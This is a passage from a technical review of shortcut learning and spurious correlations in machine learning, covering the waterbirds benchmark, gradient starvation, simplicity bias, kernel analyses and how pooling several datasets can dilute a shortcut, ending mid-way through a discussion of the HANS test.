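# Shortcut learning, spurious correlations and training on multiple datasets

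## What a shortcut is and how it enters a dataset

To train a machine-learning model, a developer collects inputs, such as photographs, labels each one, and adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels. Sometimes the model relies on a feature the developer didn't intend it to use, one that correlates with the label in the collected examples but not elsewhere. Researchers call this shortcut learning. One remedy they propose is to train on several datasets at once, because a pattern that misleads the model in one dataset may be absent or reversed in another.

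In a much-used demonstration from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task was to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds had an ocean or a lake behind them and 95% of the landbirds had a forest. The rest had the opposite background. A standard image classifier trained on this data was right 97.3% of the time on new images with the same mix of birds and backgrounds, but 60.0% of the time on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, where random guessing would get 50%.

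A rule that looked only at the background would score 95% on the training mix and 0% on the two mismatched combinations. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after a single pass through the data, their classifier came close to these scores, with 93.8% on average and 6.7% on its worst combination. Training for longer raised accuracy on the worst combination to 60.0%. By then the classifier labelled every training image correctly, including the mismatched ones, but it still mislabelled many new mismatched images.

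The background rule is a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the training data and on similar test data but fails when conditions change. A model learns a shortcut from a spurious correlation in the data, which is an association between a feature and the label that holds in some datasets and can weaken or reverse in others. A dataset can contain a spurious correlation that a given model never uses.

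The classifier came out of ordinary training, whose formal name is empirical risk minimization (ERM). Given n training examples with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, and a loss ℓ that measures how wrong a prediction is, ordinary training looks for the model f with the smallest average loss over all of them pooled together:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Every example has the same weight in this average. About 240 of the bird dataset's 4,795 training images are counterexamples, images for which the shortcut gives the wrong label. Only 56 of these show a waterbird on land.

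The 97.3% is in-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on new data from the same distribution as the training data. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data from a different distribution, such as pictures by a photographer who specializes in ducks that nest in woods. The 60.0% is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among subgroups of the data, which researchers usually define by the label together with the value of the shortcut feature. If a new dataset contains the same four kinds of picture in different proportions, average accuracy on it cannot fall below the worst-group accuracy. This bound does not cover other changes, such as pictures taken at night or drawn in pencil.

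### Why a held-out test does not expose a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the phenomenon its name. Related failures already had names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was responding to the questioner's face. Geirhos and colleagues described all of these in terms of which tests a decision rule can pass.

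Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network that must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this training set. One uses shape, one counts white pixels (the moons are smaller), and one uses position. All three also solve a test set with the same layout. The simple network they trained used position, and its accuracy dropped to that of random guessing when they moved the shapes around.

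Geirhos and colleagues sort rules by which data they work on. Many rules fail even on the training data. Some fit the training data but fail on fresh examples of the same kind, which is overfitting. Shortcuts work on fresh examples of the same kind but fail on examples that differ in some systematic way. Only the intended solution, which for the star and moon pictures is to classify by shape, works on those too. Nothing in the pictures marks shape as the intended rule, and Geirhos and colleagues note that people bring that expectation with them.

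The usual check on a model doesn't catch a shortcut because developers split the data after the correlation has entered it. They split at random, train on one part and test on the other, so both parts have the same correlations. The held-out score estimates average accuracy under the distribution that produced the training data, and under that distribution the rule that classifies birds by background alone is 95% accurate. A larger held-out set would measure that accuracy more precisely but wouldn't lower it.

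Someone who already suspects that a model relies on the background can check this with the same held-out data by scoring the mismatched pictures separately. This requires a record of the background in every picture and enough mismatched pictures to measure accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues had the record because they had made the images. They also gave each kind of bird equal numbers of land and water backgrounds in the test set, because the rare groups would have been too small to measure at the training proportions. They then reweighted the results to obtain the 97.3%. Most developers cannot create more examples of a rare group, and if the correlation in the source is perfect, there are no mismatched pictures to score.

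Random splitting also throws information away. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) use the example of MNIST, a popular collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. After shuffling, nobody can tell whether a pattern holds for every writer or only for some. Arjovsky and colleagues propose keeping the sources separate and call each one an environment (some papers say "domain"), which is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a country or a year. If Rᵉ(f) is the expected loss of model f in environment e, they want the largest Rᵉ(f) to be small over all the environments the model might meet, including those absent from the training data.

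A test on data from elsewhere can therefore expose a shortcut that a held-out test misses. It does not identify the shortcut with certainty, because data from elsewhere may be harder for other reasons. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) gives an example of this problem from natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Models for this task tend to answer "follows" whenever the two sentences share most of their words. On a challenge set built to expose this shortcut, the language model RoBERTa-large was right on 56.2% of the pairs where the second sentence did not follow. It was right on 93.6% of high-overlap pairs of the same kind from the original dataset. The challenge set also requires models to understand passive constructions and words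 like "probably", which are rare in the original data, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with shared words.

### Causal and anti-causal features

How a shortcut gets into a dataset depends on what causes what. A causal feature influences the label. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of product reviews labeled with the number of readers who voted them helpful. The review's text is a causal feature because its content affects how readers vote.

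An anti-causal feature is one that the label produces, as a disease produces a symptom. Classifiers often predict from such features. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of handwritten digit recognition. A person's intention to write a 7 moves the hand, which produces the image, so a classifier that recovers the 7 from the image predicts a cause from its effect. The shape of a 7 reliably indicates what the writer meant, and an anti-causal feature can be as stable across datasets as a causal one.

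The causal direction between input and label is sometimes debatable. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue in which one character holds that image classification is mostly causal, because people produce the labels by looking at the pixels. The other character replies that if the label for an X-ray comes from a biopsy, the X-ray did not cause it. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, finds the same ambiguity in text, where either the writer had the label in mind or an annotator inferred it from the words. Deciding whether a feature is causal therefore requires knowing how the labels were produced.

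### Three ways a feature comes to predict a label

A feature can predict a label without influencing it. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three mechanisms that cause this, following terminology from Veitch and colleagues, and reports separate experiments on each.

The label may generate the feature:

label → feature

Suppose staff on a hospital ward clip a red tag to the chart of every patient with a confirmed infection, and someone then trains a model to predict infection from photographs of the charts. The tag predicts the label perfectly on that ward, but is no help on a ward where red means an allergy. Fever is also an effect of infection, but it results from human physiology, which is much the same in every hospital, while the tag depends on a local habit.

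A shortcut like the red tag arose in natural language inference. Crowdworkers wrote many of the sentence pairs, and Joshi and colleagues point out that the workers tended to write contradictions by negating the first sentence, so words like "never" and "nothing" became signs of the label "contradiction". Sagawa and colleagues trained the language model BERT on such data and grouped the examples by label and by whether they contained a negation word. Its accuracy was 82.5% on average but 65.7% in the worst group.

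A hidden common cause may produce both:

label ← common cause → feature

Veitch and colleagues imagine that people who review books are more cheerful than people who review clothing, and that people who buy books are also more likely to mark a review as helpful. The type of product then affects both how cheerful a review is and how many helpful votes it gets. A model trained on all the reviews together will rate cheerful reviews as helpful, even if cheerfulness doesn't make a review more helpful. Geirhos and colleagues report a medical case with the same structure. A model for detecting pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan. The hospital determined which token appeared, and pneumonia was more frequent at some hospitals than at others.

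The selection of examples may tie the feature to the label:

label → selection ← feature

A feature and a label that are unrelated in the world can become correlated in a dataset if both affect which examples are included. Veitch and colleagues give the example of a dataset that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. Most romantic comedies get that many, but a horror film has to be excellent to do so. Suppose there are 1,000 films of each genre, half of each genre is good, and the dataset includes every romantic comedy but only the good horror films. Genre is unrelated to quality among the original 2,000 films, but in the dataset all 500 horror films are good, compared with 500 of the 1,000 romantic comedies.

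A correlation between birds and backgrounds could arise in any of these three ways. Sagawa and colleagues chose a background for each bird based on its label, so in their dataset the label caused the background. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, attribute the correlation in the same example to a common cause, because a bird's body and abilities determine both its category and where it lives. A picture editor who rejects photographs of ducks in forests would create the correlation by selection. A table that counts birds by category and background could look identical in all three cases.

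The source of a correlation affects how it can change, and so what a remedy has to do. If a common cause creates the correlation, it shifts when the cause becomes more or less frequent, as when books are rare in the training data and common in use. If selection creates it, it shifts when the selection criterion changes, as when a model trained on much-reviewed films has to judge all films. Veitch and colleagues derive statistical conditions that a model must meet for its predictions never to change when an irrelevant attribute does. These conditions depend on the causal structure. When the text causes the label and a common cause creates the correlation, the model's predictions must have the same distribution for every value of the attribute. When the label causes the text, the predictions must have the same distribution for every value of the attribute among examples that share a label.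 In general a model cannot satisfy both conditions, and enforcing the wrong one can discard useful information or leave the dependence in place.

Steinmann and colleagues also distinguish correlations that exist in the world from correlations that sampling creates. Waterbirds spend more time on water than other birds do, so even a perfectly random sample of birds would show that correlation. If a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures, that correlation comes from how the pictures were collected, and better sampling would remove it. More data alone removes neither kind, and Geirhos and colleagues observe that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

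### Two meanings of "spurious"

In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, in which two quantities are correlated by chance or because something else causes both. For example, Schölkopf and colleagues use the case of storks, whose number in a country helps to predict its birth rate, although bringing in more storks would not raise it.

When machine-learning researchers call a correlation spurious, they more often mean that it is unreliable. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious if we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. A textbook, *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024), describes an approach that defines correlations as causal if they hold both in training and at test time, and as spurious otherwise. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) reviewed the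 objections to spurious correlations in 287 papers. The objection was that the correlation fails to generalize in 44% of papers, that it is irrelevant to the task in 36%, that it does harm in 28%, and that a human would not use it in 18%. Causality came up in only 4%. Some papers raised more than one objection.

The two meanings often apply to the same correlations, and Eisenstein offers a reason. When conditions change, they usually change only a few parts of a causal system, and in language the frequencies of things change more readily than the meanings of words. Eisenstein's example is a set of restaurant reviews in which pizza tends to get praise and sushi tends to get complaints. Other reviewers could have the opposite tastes, but it is much harder to imagine them using "delicious" as a complaint. Suppose positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews each make up (1 + α)/4 of the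 data, and negative pizza reviews and positive sushi reviews each make up (1 − α)/4. A model that predicts praise from "pizza" and complaint from "sushi" is right with probability (1 + α)/2, which is 90% when α is 0.8. Among reviewers with the opposite tastes, α is −0.8 and the same model is right 10% of the time.

This is only a tendency, and there are exceptions in both directions. Bell and Wang give the example of the moon's phase, which affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night. The correlation between tide and brightness is therefore non-causal, but it is also stable, and a model that predicted tides from brightness might do reasonably well.

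A causal feature, one that affects the label, can also become a shortcut. Joshi and colleagues separate two kinds of feature that researchers have called spurious. The name of a film's director is irrelevant to whether a review is favourable, and a good model should ignore it. A negation word in natural language inference does matter, since deleting "not" from a sentence can turn a contradiction into something else. Joshi and colleagues distinguish the two kinds using two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were different, and the probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example without it would produce the label. The director's name scores low on both. "Not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a model has to use it together with the rest of the sentence. How often "not" accompanies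 a contradiction varies from dataset to dataset, so a model that relies on that frequency has learned a shortcut.

The data alone do not determine which features a model should use. Steinmann and colleagues point out that if the task were to sort bird pictures by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird would be the distraction. Eisenstein concludes that any useful definition of spuriousness requires knowledge of the subject matter.

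From here on, this report uses "spurious" in the second sense, unstable across datasets, and "causal" only for features that influence the label. The correlation between tides and bright nights is therefore non-causal, but it isn't spurious if all the measurements come from dark coasts. It becomes spurious if the data also include an environment with street lamps.

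## Why training picks up shortcuts

Ordinary training can favour a less reliable feature over a more reliable one because some features lower the loss faster than others. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, starts with an untrained model and takes many small steps. Each step changes the model's weights, its adjustable numbers, in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. How quickly a feature gains influence depends on both how well it predicts the label and how strongly it shows up in the input.

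### A worked example

Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, equally common, and each input has two features. The true feature, which the developer wants the model to use, is +1 or −1 and has the same sign as the label 90% of the time. Its correlation with the label is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The shortcut is +2 or −2 and has the same sign as the label 80% of the time, a correlation of 0.6. A linear logistic model computes an output

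f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and predicts the label from the sign of f. Its loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−yf)). The product yf is the margin, which is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the model's confidence.

With both weights at zero, the output is zero for every example, and gradient descent raises each weight at a rate proportional to the average of y times the feature. That average is the feature's scale times its correlation, which is 0.8 for the true feature and 1.2 for the shortcut. A feature's contribution to the output is its weight times its value, so the scale enters a second time:

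initial growth of contribution ∝ scale² × correlation

This gives 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 for the true feature and 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 for the shortcut. The shortcut's contribution grows three times as fast, so the model follows the shortcut whenever the two features disagree. Its accuracy is 80%, although 90% was possible.

In a model this small, the shortcut's lead is temporary. If the two features make their errors independently and there is plenty of data, training ends when each feature's contribution equals its log-odds. These are log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 for the true feature and log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.4 for the shortcut, so the trained model follows the true feature whenever the two disagree. But when the shortcut has reached about four fifths of its final contribution, the true feature has reached only about a third of its own, and if training stopped at that point, the model would follow the shortcut instead.

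A condition of the same form holds for very wide neural networks. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, assume that the input splits into a true part and a spurious part, with strengths βᶜ and βˢ, and that the spurious part agrees with the label in a fraction α of the examples. The shortcut's correlation is then 2α − 1. If βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ, the expected margin is initially negative on every counterexample and positive on every other example. To see this in a real network, they trained an image classifier on Sagawa and colleagues' bird photographs and fed it birds and backgrounds separately. For landbirds on land, its output settled much faster for the backgrounds than for the birds.

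### Gradient starvation

A head start can last because learning the shortcut removes most of the gradient signal for learning anything else. Under the logistic loss, an example with margin m affects the gradient with weight 1/(1 + eᵐ). This weight is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.05 when the margin is 3, and 0.95 when it is −3. Once the shortcut fits most examples, those examples have almost no effect on the gradient, even though they also contain the true feature. The model then learns the true feature mainly from the counterexamples. In the worked example, the true feature's growth has slowed by more than half by the time the shortcut reaches four fifths of its final contribution.

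The name "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which analysed a simplified network trained on data where one feature appeared in every example of a class and another appeared in only some. The network learned the rarer feature more slowly because the common one had already reduced the loss.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally defined the idea in *Gradient Starvation*. They split a network's output into features, each with a strength. In their definition, one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly in the training examples. The proof covers two-class problems and networks wide enough to behave as linear functions of their weights.

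Pezeshki and colleagues also showed the effect in a network with 500 hidden units that had to separate two curved bands of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the bands, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then moved the bands slightly apart, so that a straight line just fitted between them. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training did not restore the curved boundary, and neither did weight decay (which pulls all weights towards zero) or dropout (which switches off random units during training).

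Pezeshki and colleagues describe a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can reach zero loss by reading the arrows. The book contains everything needed to learn chess, but once the network has learned to read the arrows, no error remains to drive further learning. On this view, the harm comes from failing to learn the true feature, and a network that had learned both chess and the arrows might still choose good moves when the arrows are removed.

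### Simplicity bias

A feature can also be easy to learn because a simple rule is enough to use it. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. They built datasets in which a single cut along one coordinate separated positive from negative examples, while the labels alternated across five or seven bands along each of the other coordinates.

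When every coordinate predicted the label perfectly, the networks used only the simplest one. After Shah and colleagues shuffled all the complex coordinates across examples, the networks still ranked the examples perfectly, but shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the ranking to chance. This was true even with 249 complex coordinates and one simple one. They found the same with images that stacked a handwritten 0 on a car or a 1 on a truck. Four standard image classifiers reached 100% accuracy from the digits and ignored the vehicles, though one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

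In another experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature less reliable than the complex ones. They added noise to the simple coordinate, so that the best rule using it alone was right 95% of the time, and left the seven-band coordinates perfectly predictive. Networks trained without the simple coordinate reached 100% test accuracy. Networks trained with it, on the same number of examples, reached about 95%, and shuffling that coordinate reduced them to random guessing. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help. Most of these networks fitted more than 99% of their training examples, so they must have fitted many of the noisy ones in ways that did not generalize.

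Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer and data with one simple coordinate, one three-band coordinate and noise. The weights on the simple coordinate end up roughly √d times as large as those on the three-band coordinate, where d is the number of coordinates. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later gave a general definition of a feature for such networks and showed that the bias exists under that definition.

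Models can learn shortcuts even in simple settings. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, showed that a linear classifier can depend on a shortcut even when the true feature alone would classify every training example correctly. They found that this happens partly because gradient descent is slow to correct an early reliance on the shortcut.

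### Shortcuts in the neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel makes it possible to calculate which patterns a network learns fastest. For two inputs x and x′, it measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the output on x:

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. In an infinitely wide network the kernel stays constant during training. Its eigenfunctions are patterns of outputs across the data that the kernel only rescales, each by a factor called its eigenvalue, λ. With squared-error loss and learning rate η, the error along each pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt) over training time t. If one eigenvalue is three times another, the error along the faster pattern is down to 5% when 37% remains along the slower one.

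The worked example fits this description approximately. The kernel of a linear model is the product x · x′. If the two features were uncorrelated, each would be an eigenfunction whose eigenvalue is its squared scale, 4 for the shortcut and 1 for the true feature. The correlations, 0.6 and 0.8, measure how much of the label lies along each feature.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) apply the neural tangent kernel to clustered data in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. They assume a linear network and Gaussian clusters, with most examples in clusters where the shortcut agrees with the label. The eigenvalue for a direction rises with the share of examples in clusters that lie in that direction, so the network learns the patterns of the large clusters first.

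They also derive how much influence each cluster has once training has finished. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the weight on the direction of cluster k has size

πₖmₖ / (s² + πₖmₖ²)

where πₖ is the cluster's share of the data, mₖ is the distance of its centre from the origin, and s² is the average variance within clusters. Take mₖ = 1 and s² = 0.25. A cluster with 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.64, and a cluster of counterexamples with 5% gets 0.17. If the examples in each cluster were identical, s² would be zero and both weights would be 1. The large clusters keep their advantage because examples vary within clusters. This part of the analysis doesn't need infinite width, since it describes the linear function that fits the data best under squared error.

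For a more realistic test, Lim and colleagues used ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the bird photographs and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is correlated with gender. The shortcut labels matched the top eigenfunctions of the network's kernel more closely than the true labels did. However, the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by looking at the trained network's predictions on test images, so the experiment supports a link between the kernel and what the network learns but does not test whether the kernel can predict an unknown shortcut.

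### A proof for the XOR model

The kernel theory treats a network's features as fixed, but practical networks learn new features as they train. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved a result for a network that learns features in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input is a list of d numbers, each either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same. This rule is called XOR, and under it neither number predicts the label on its own. The third number is the shortcut, which agrees with the label with probability 1 − λ, where λ is now the share of counterexamples. The remaining numbers are noise.

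The network has two layers of weights, and both are trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples at each step. Every batch is new, so the network cannot memorize a fixed training set. LaBonte and Muthukumar follow each unit of the network through training:

1. In a very short opening phase, the sign of the unit's weight on the shortcut comes to match the sign of its output weight, so that the unit pushes predictions the way the shortcut points.
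2. The shortcut weight then grows exponentially. The XOR component can grow exponentially as well, but the constant push that starts it off is smaller by a factor of about √d.
3. Once the margins on most examples are large, the shortcut's growth slows, and the XOR component's growth almost stops. This is gradient starvation in a network that learns its own features.

Suppose the network trains for about as many steps as it would need to learn XOR without a shortcut. As d grows, its accuracy after those steps approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% on the counterexamples. The theorem requires small initial weights, large batches and a share of counterexamples that falls towards zero faster than 1/log d.

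If the share of counterexamples, λ, stays fixed, the outcome can differ. The shortcut stops growing when its margin reaches log((1 − λ)/λ), the same log-odds as in the worked example. The counterexamples still have large losses, which keep the XOR component growing. In a simplified version with a single unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar find that this component grows exponentially at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ). The rate is 0.40 when 10% of the examples are counterexamples and 0.09 when 1% are, so with a tenth as many counterexamples, the component takes more than four times as long to grow by the same factor.

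Their simulations with d = 100 agree with this account. When the correlation was weak enough, several of the ten units learned XOR, the true rule, around step 500, while others kept the shortcut. There is still no proof for the full network with a fixed share of counterexamples.

### When networks later abandon a shortcut

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, instead explain the switch through weight decay. They consider a network that could fit its training data perfectly using either a shortcut or the intended features. They assume that training finds the shortcut solution first and that this solution has a larger norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). After the loss reaches zero, weight decay keeps shrinking the weights and eventually moves the network to the smaller-norm solution, which uses the intended features.

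Each step multiplies the squared norm by about 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is now the strength of weight decay. The delay is therefore proportional to

(1/ηλ) log(V_shortcut / V_intended)

where each V is the squared norm of a solution. With a learning rate of 0.001, weight decay of 0.1 and a tenfold difference in squared norm, the switch takes about 23,000 steps. The account predicts that very weak decay leaves the shortcut in place, moderate decay removes it after a delay, and very strong decay prevents the network from learning at all.

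The assumption about norms is doubtful. Truong and Truong argue that a shortcut needs large weights because it concentrates the prediction in a few directions, but they also say that training reaches the shortcut first because its norm is smaller.

Their experiments give mixed support to the theory, which predicts that moderate decay should do best. They added coloured borders to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so that the border colour matched the class 95% of the time, and tested the networks on pictures without borders. A six-layer network scored 58–69% with weak decay, 55–58% with moderate decay and 26–44% with strong decay. ResNet-18 came closer to the prediction, scoring 73.9%, 78.1% and 74.7% as decay increased. The predicted link between the strength of decay and the length of the delay did not appear in the six-layer network.

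On the bird photographs, worst-group accuracy stayed between 7% and 9% at every weight decay setting. On CelebA, with smiling as the label and blond hair as the spurious feature, it fell from 89.1% to 87.0% as weight decay increased. Truong and Truong attribute these results to features that do not separate by norm, and they restrict their theory to cases where the features do. A developer would need to know whether the features separate by norm before relying on weight decay to remove a shortcut.

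### What model size, regularization and more data can change

A larger model can represent more complicated features, but training may not find them. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, networks with up to 2,000 hidden units still used only the simple coordinate. In one of Truong and Truong's comparisons, the larger network did better. ResNet-18 without normalization layers scored 69.8% on borderless pictures, and the six-layer network, with about a fortieth of the parameters, scored 61.6%. They ran this comparison once, and the two networks also differ in design.

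Depth made a larger difference in *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026). Chou and Hoang trained tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify the sum of five integers as odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest integer was odd or even. When the shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples, a two-layer model reached 100% accuracy on examples where the shortcut gave the wrong answer in 23 of 30 runs, while the smallest one-layer model never did.

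When the shortcut agreed with the label 50% of the time, and so carried no information, the two-layer model never succeeded and the one-layer model succeeded in 10 runs. Chou and Hoang suggest that a well-learned shortcut can help a sufficiently deep model because the easy examples stop affecting the gradient. The counterexamples, whose combined gradient is 9 to 17 times as large, can then reorganize the network. The same shrinking of gradients causes starvation, but here it would have the opposite effect. Their measurements are consistent with this explanation but do not test it directly, and four synthetic tasks give little reason to expect the 50% result to hold for photographs.

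Regularization, which is any change to training that discourages certain solutions, has had equally mixed results. When Chou and Hoang quadrupled weight decay, 21 of 30 two-layer runs still solved the counterexamples at some point, but 15 of those later returned to the shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty on large outputs, so that the network could not become very confident from the shortcut alone. On CelebA, with hair colour as the label, this raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%.

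They also tested the penalty on handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the label in training and usually contradicted it in the test. Accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%, though they had used the test data to choose the training settings. The penalized network had still learned the colours, but its colour-based predictions were less confident, so the digit's shape could determine the output. Lim and colleagues show that in linear networks, as the penalty becomes very strong, the balance between features approaches the one that squared-error loss produces, which still favours the large clusters.

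The randomness of SGD may act as a regularizer too. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) assume that the network has already split into separate parts for the two features, and derive that training on the whole dataset at each step favours the shortcut, while training on small batches favours the true feature. In their experiments with coloured digits, smaller batches reduced reliance on colour. These results are compatible with LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem that SGD learns the shortcut, because that theorem concerns large batches and very rare counterexamples.

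More data of the same kind moves a model towards whatever predicts best in that data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The description's length is the number of bits needed to describe the rule plus the number needed to correct its predictions on the training examples. In the worked example, the corrections take 0.72 bits per label for the shortcut and 0.47 for the true feature. If the rule for the true feature takes 1,000 more bits to describe, the shortcut gives the shorter description up to about 4,000 examples, and the true feature does beyond that.

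Marty and colleagues tested this on digits with a colour and a small watermark. Across their configurations, the dataset size at which the networks changed their main feature correlated with the predicted size at 0.976. More data did not always help, as reliance on the digit's shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes. With more data than that, the networks relied instead on the watermarks, which were hard to learn but very predictive, and which depended on the environment an image came from.

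The theory describes an ideal learner, and real training can need more data than the theory suggests. Shah and colleagues' networks had enough examples to learn the complex features perfectly but still relied on the 95% rule. If a shortcut has no counterexamples, more data of the same kind cannot help. When the border colour matched the class in all of Truong and Truong's training pictures, accuracy on pictures without borders was 10.2%, about the same as random guessing among ten classes. Accuracy rose to 74.8% when the colour matched in 80% of the training pictures, and to 78.2% when it matched in 50%. Another dataset can supply the missing counterexamples if the shortcut fails there.

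## How training on several datasets or tasks can weaken a shortcut

Adding a dataset in which a shortcut fails lowers the weight that the best classifier gives to it. Suppose the true feature agrees with a two-way label 80% of the time in every dataset. The shortcut agrees with the label 95% of the time in dataset A and 50% of the time, no better than chance, in dataset B, which is the same size. Among examples that share a label, the two features are independent. The best classifier then weights each feature by its log-odds, as in the earlier worked example. For A alone the weights are:

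true feature: log(0.80/0.20) = 1.39
shortcut: log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94

The shortcut has the larger weight, so the prediction follows it whenever the features disagree. This classifier is right 95% of the time on A and 50% on B. It would be right 5% of the time on a third dataset where the shortcut agreed with the label 5% of the time.

In the pooled data the shortcut agrees with the label in 72.5% of the examples, the average of 95% and 50%. Its weight falls to log(0.725/0.275) = 0.97, while the true feature keeps its weight of 1.39, so the classifier now follows the true feature when the two disagree. The pooled classifier is right 80% of the time on all three datasets. A developer who tested it only on A would see accuracy drop from 95% to 80% and might conclude that pooling had made the classifier worse.

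The result depends on how much of the pooled data comes from B and how often the shortcut agrees with the label there. If B makes up a share q of the pool, the shortcut agrees with the label in a fraction 0.95 − 0.45q of the examples. This falls below the true feature's 0.80 only if B supplies more than a third of the data. If the shortcut agreed with the label 5% of the time in B, more than a sixth would be enough. If it agreed 85% of the time in B, no amount of B would be enough, because the shortcut would still agree with the label more often than the true feature does.

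More datasets or tasks can weaken a shortcut in three ways. They can dilute the correlation, as in this calculation. They can supply counterexamples, from which a model can learn the true feature. And an auxiliary task, which a developer adds only for its effect on the model, can make the shared layers carry more information than the shortcut.

### The limits of dilution

The calculation assumes that the model cannot tell A from B. If it could, its best weights for the shortcut would be 2.94 in A and zero in B, and its average accuracy would be 87.5% instead of 80%. Ordinary training therefore rewards a model for detecting which dataset an example came from whenever the input reveals it. *Seeking Universal Shot Language Understanding Solutions* (2026) gives a formal argument for pooling that also assumes the input does not strongly predict its source.

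The shortcut's log-odds differ by 2.94 between A and B, while the true feature's are the same in both, so comparing the datasets would identify the shortcut as the unstable feature. Pooling averages this difference away, but some training objectives use it by comparing the datasets.

Pooling datasets also cannot weaken a shortcut that works equally well in all of them. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) reports that question-answering datasets share shortcuts in this way. Models trained on datasets that researchers had used as out-of-distribution tests relied on the same types of shortcut as models trained on the original data.

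Even when dilution works, the shortcut keeps some influence. In the calculation, the pooled classifier is 91% confident when the features agree and 60% confident when they disagree. *idSCD* (Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues, 2026) found traces of individual datasets in text classifiers trained on several. It measured how strongly a classifier associated each of many keywords with each label, then compared a classifier trained on a whole group of datasets with one trained on all but one. The change in the associations always resembled the omitted dataset's own pattern more than any other dataset's. Pooling had not erased these associations, though some may be legitimate and they don't necessarily decide any predictions.

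### Counterexamples and the HANS test

If datasets A and B have 10,000 examples each, pooling them raises the number of counterexamples from 500 to 5,500. The number matters as well as the proportion, because a neural network needs enough counterexamples to learn a rule that works on new counterexamples.

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) investigated how few counterexamples can be enough to weaken a shortcut. They studied BERT and RoBERTa, language models that learn from large amounts of unlabelled text (pre-training) before a developer trains them on a labelled task (fine-tuning). One of the tasks was natural language inference, with MNLI as the training set and word overlap as the shortcut. The test set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs that share most of their words, but in many of them the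 second sentence does not follow from the first. For example, if some actors who advised a manager saw the tourists, it does not follow that the manager saw the tourists.

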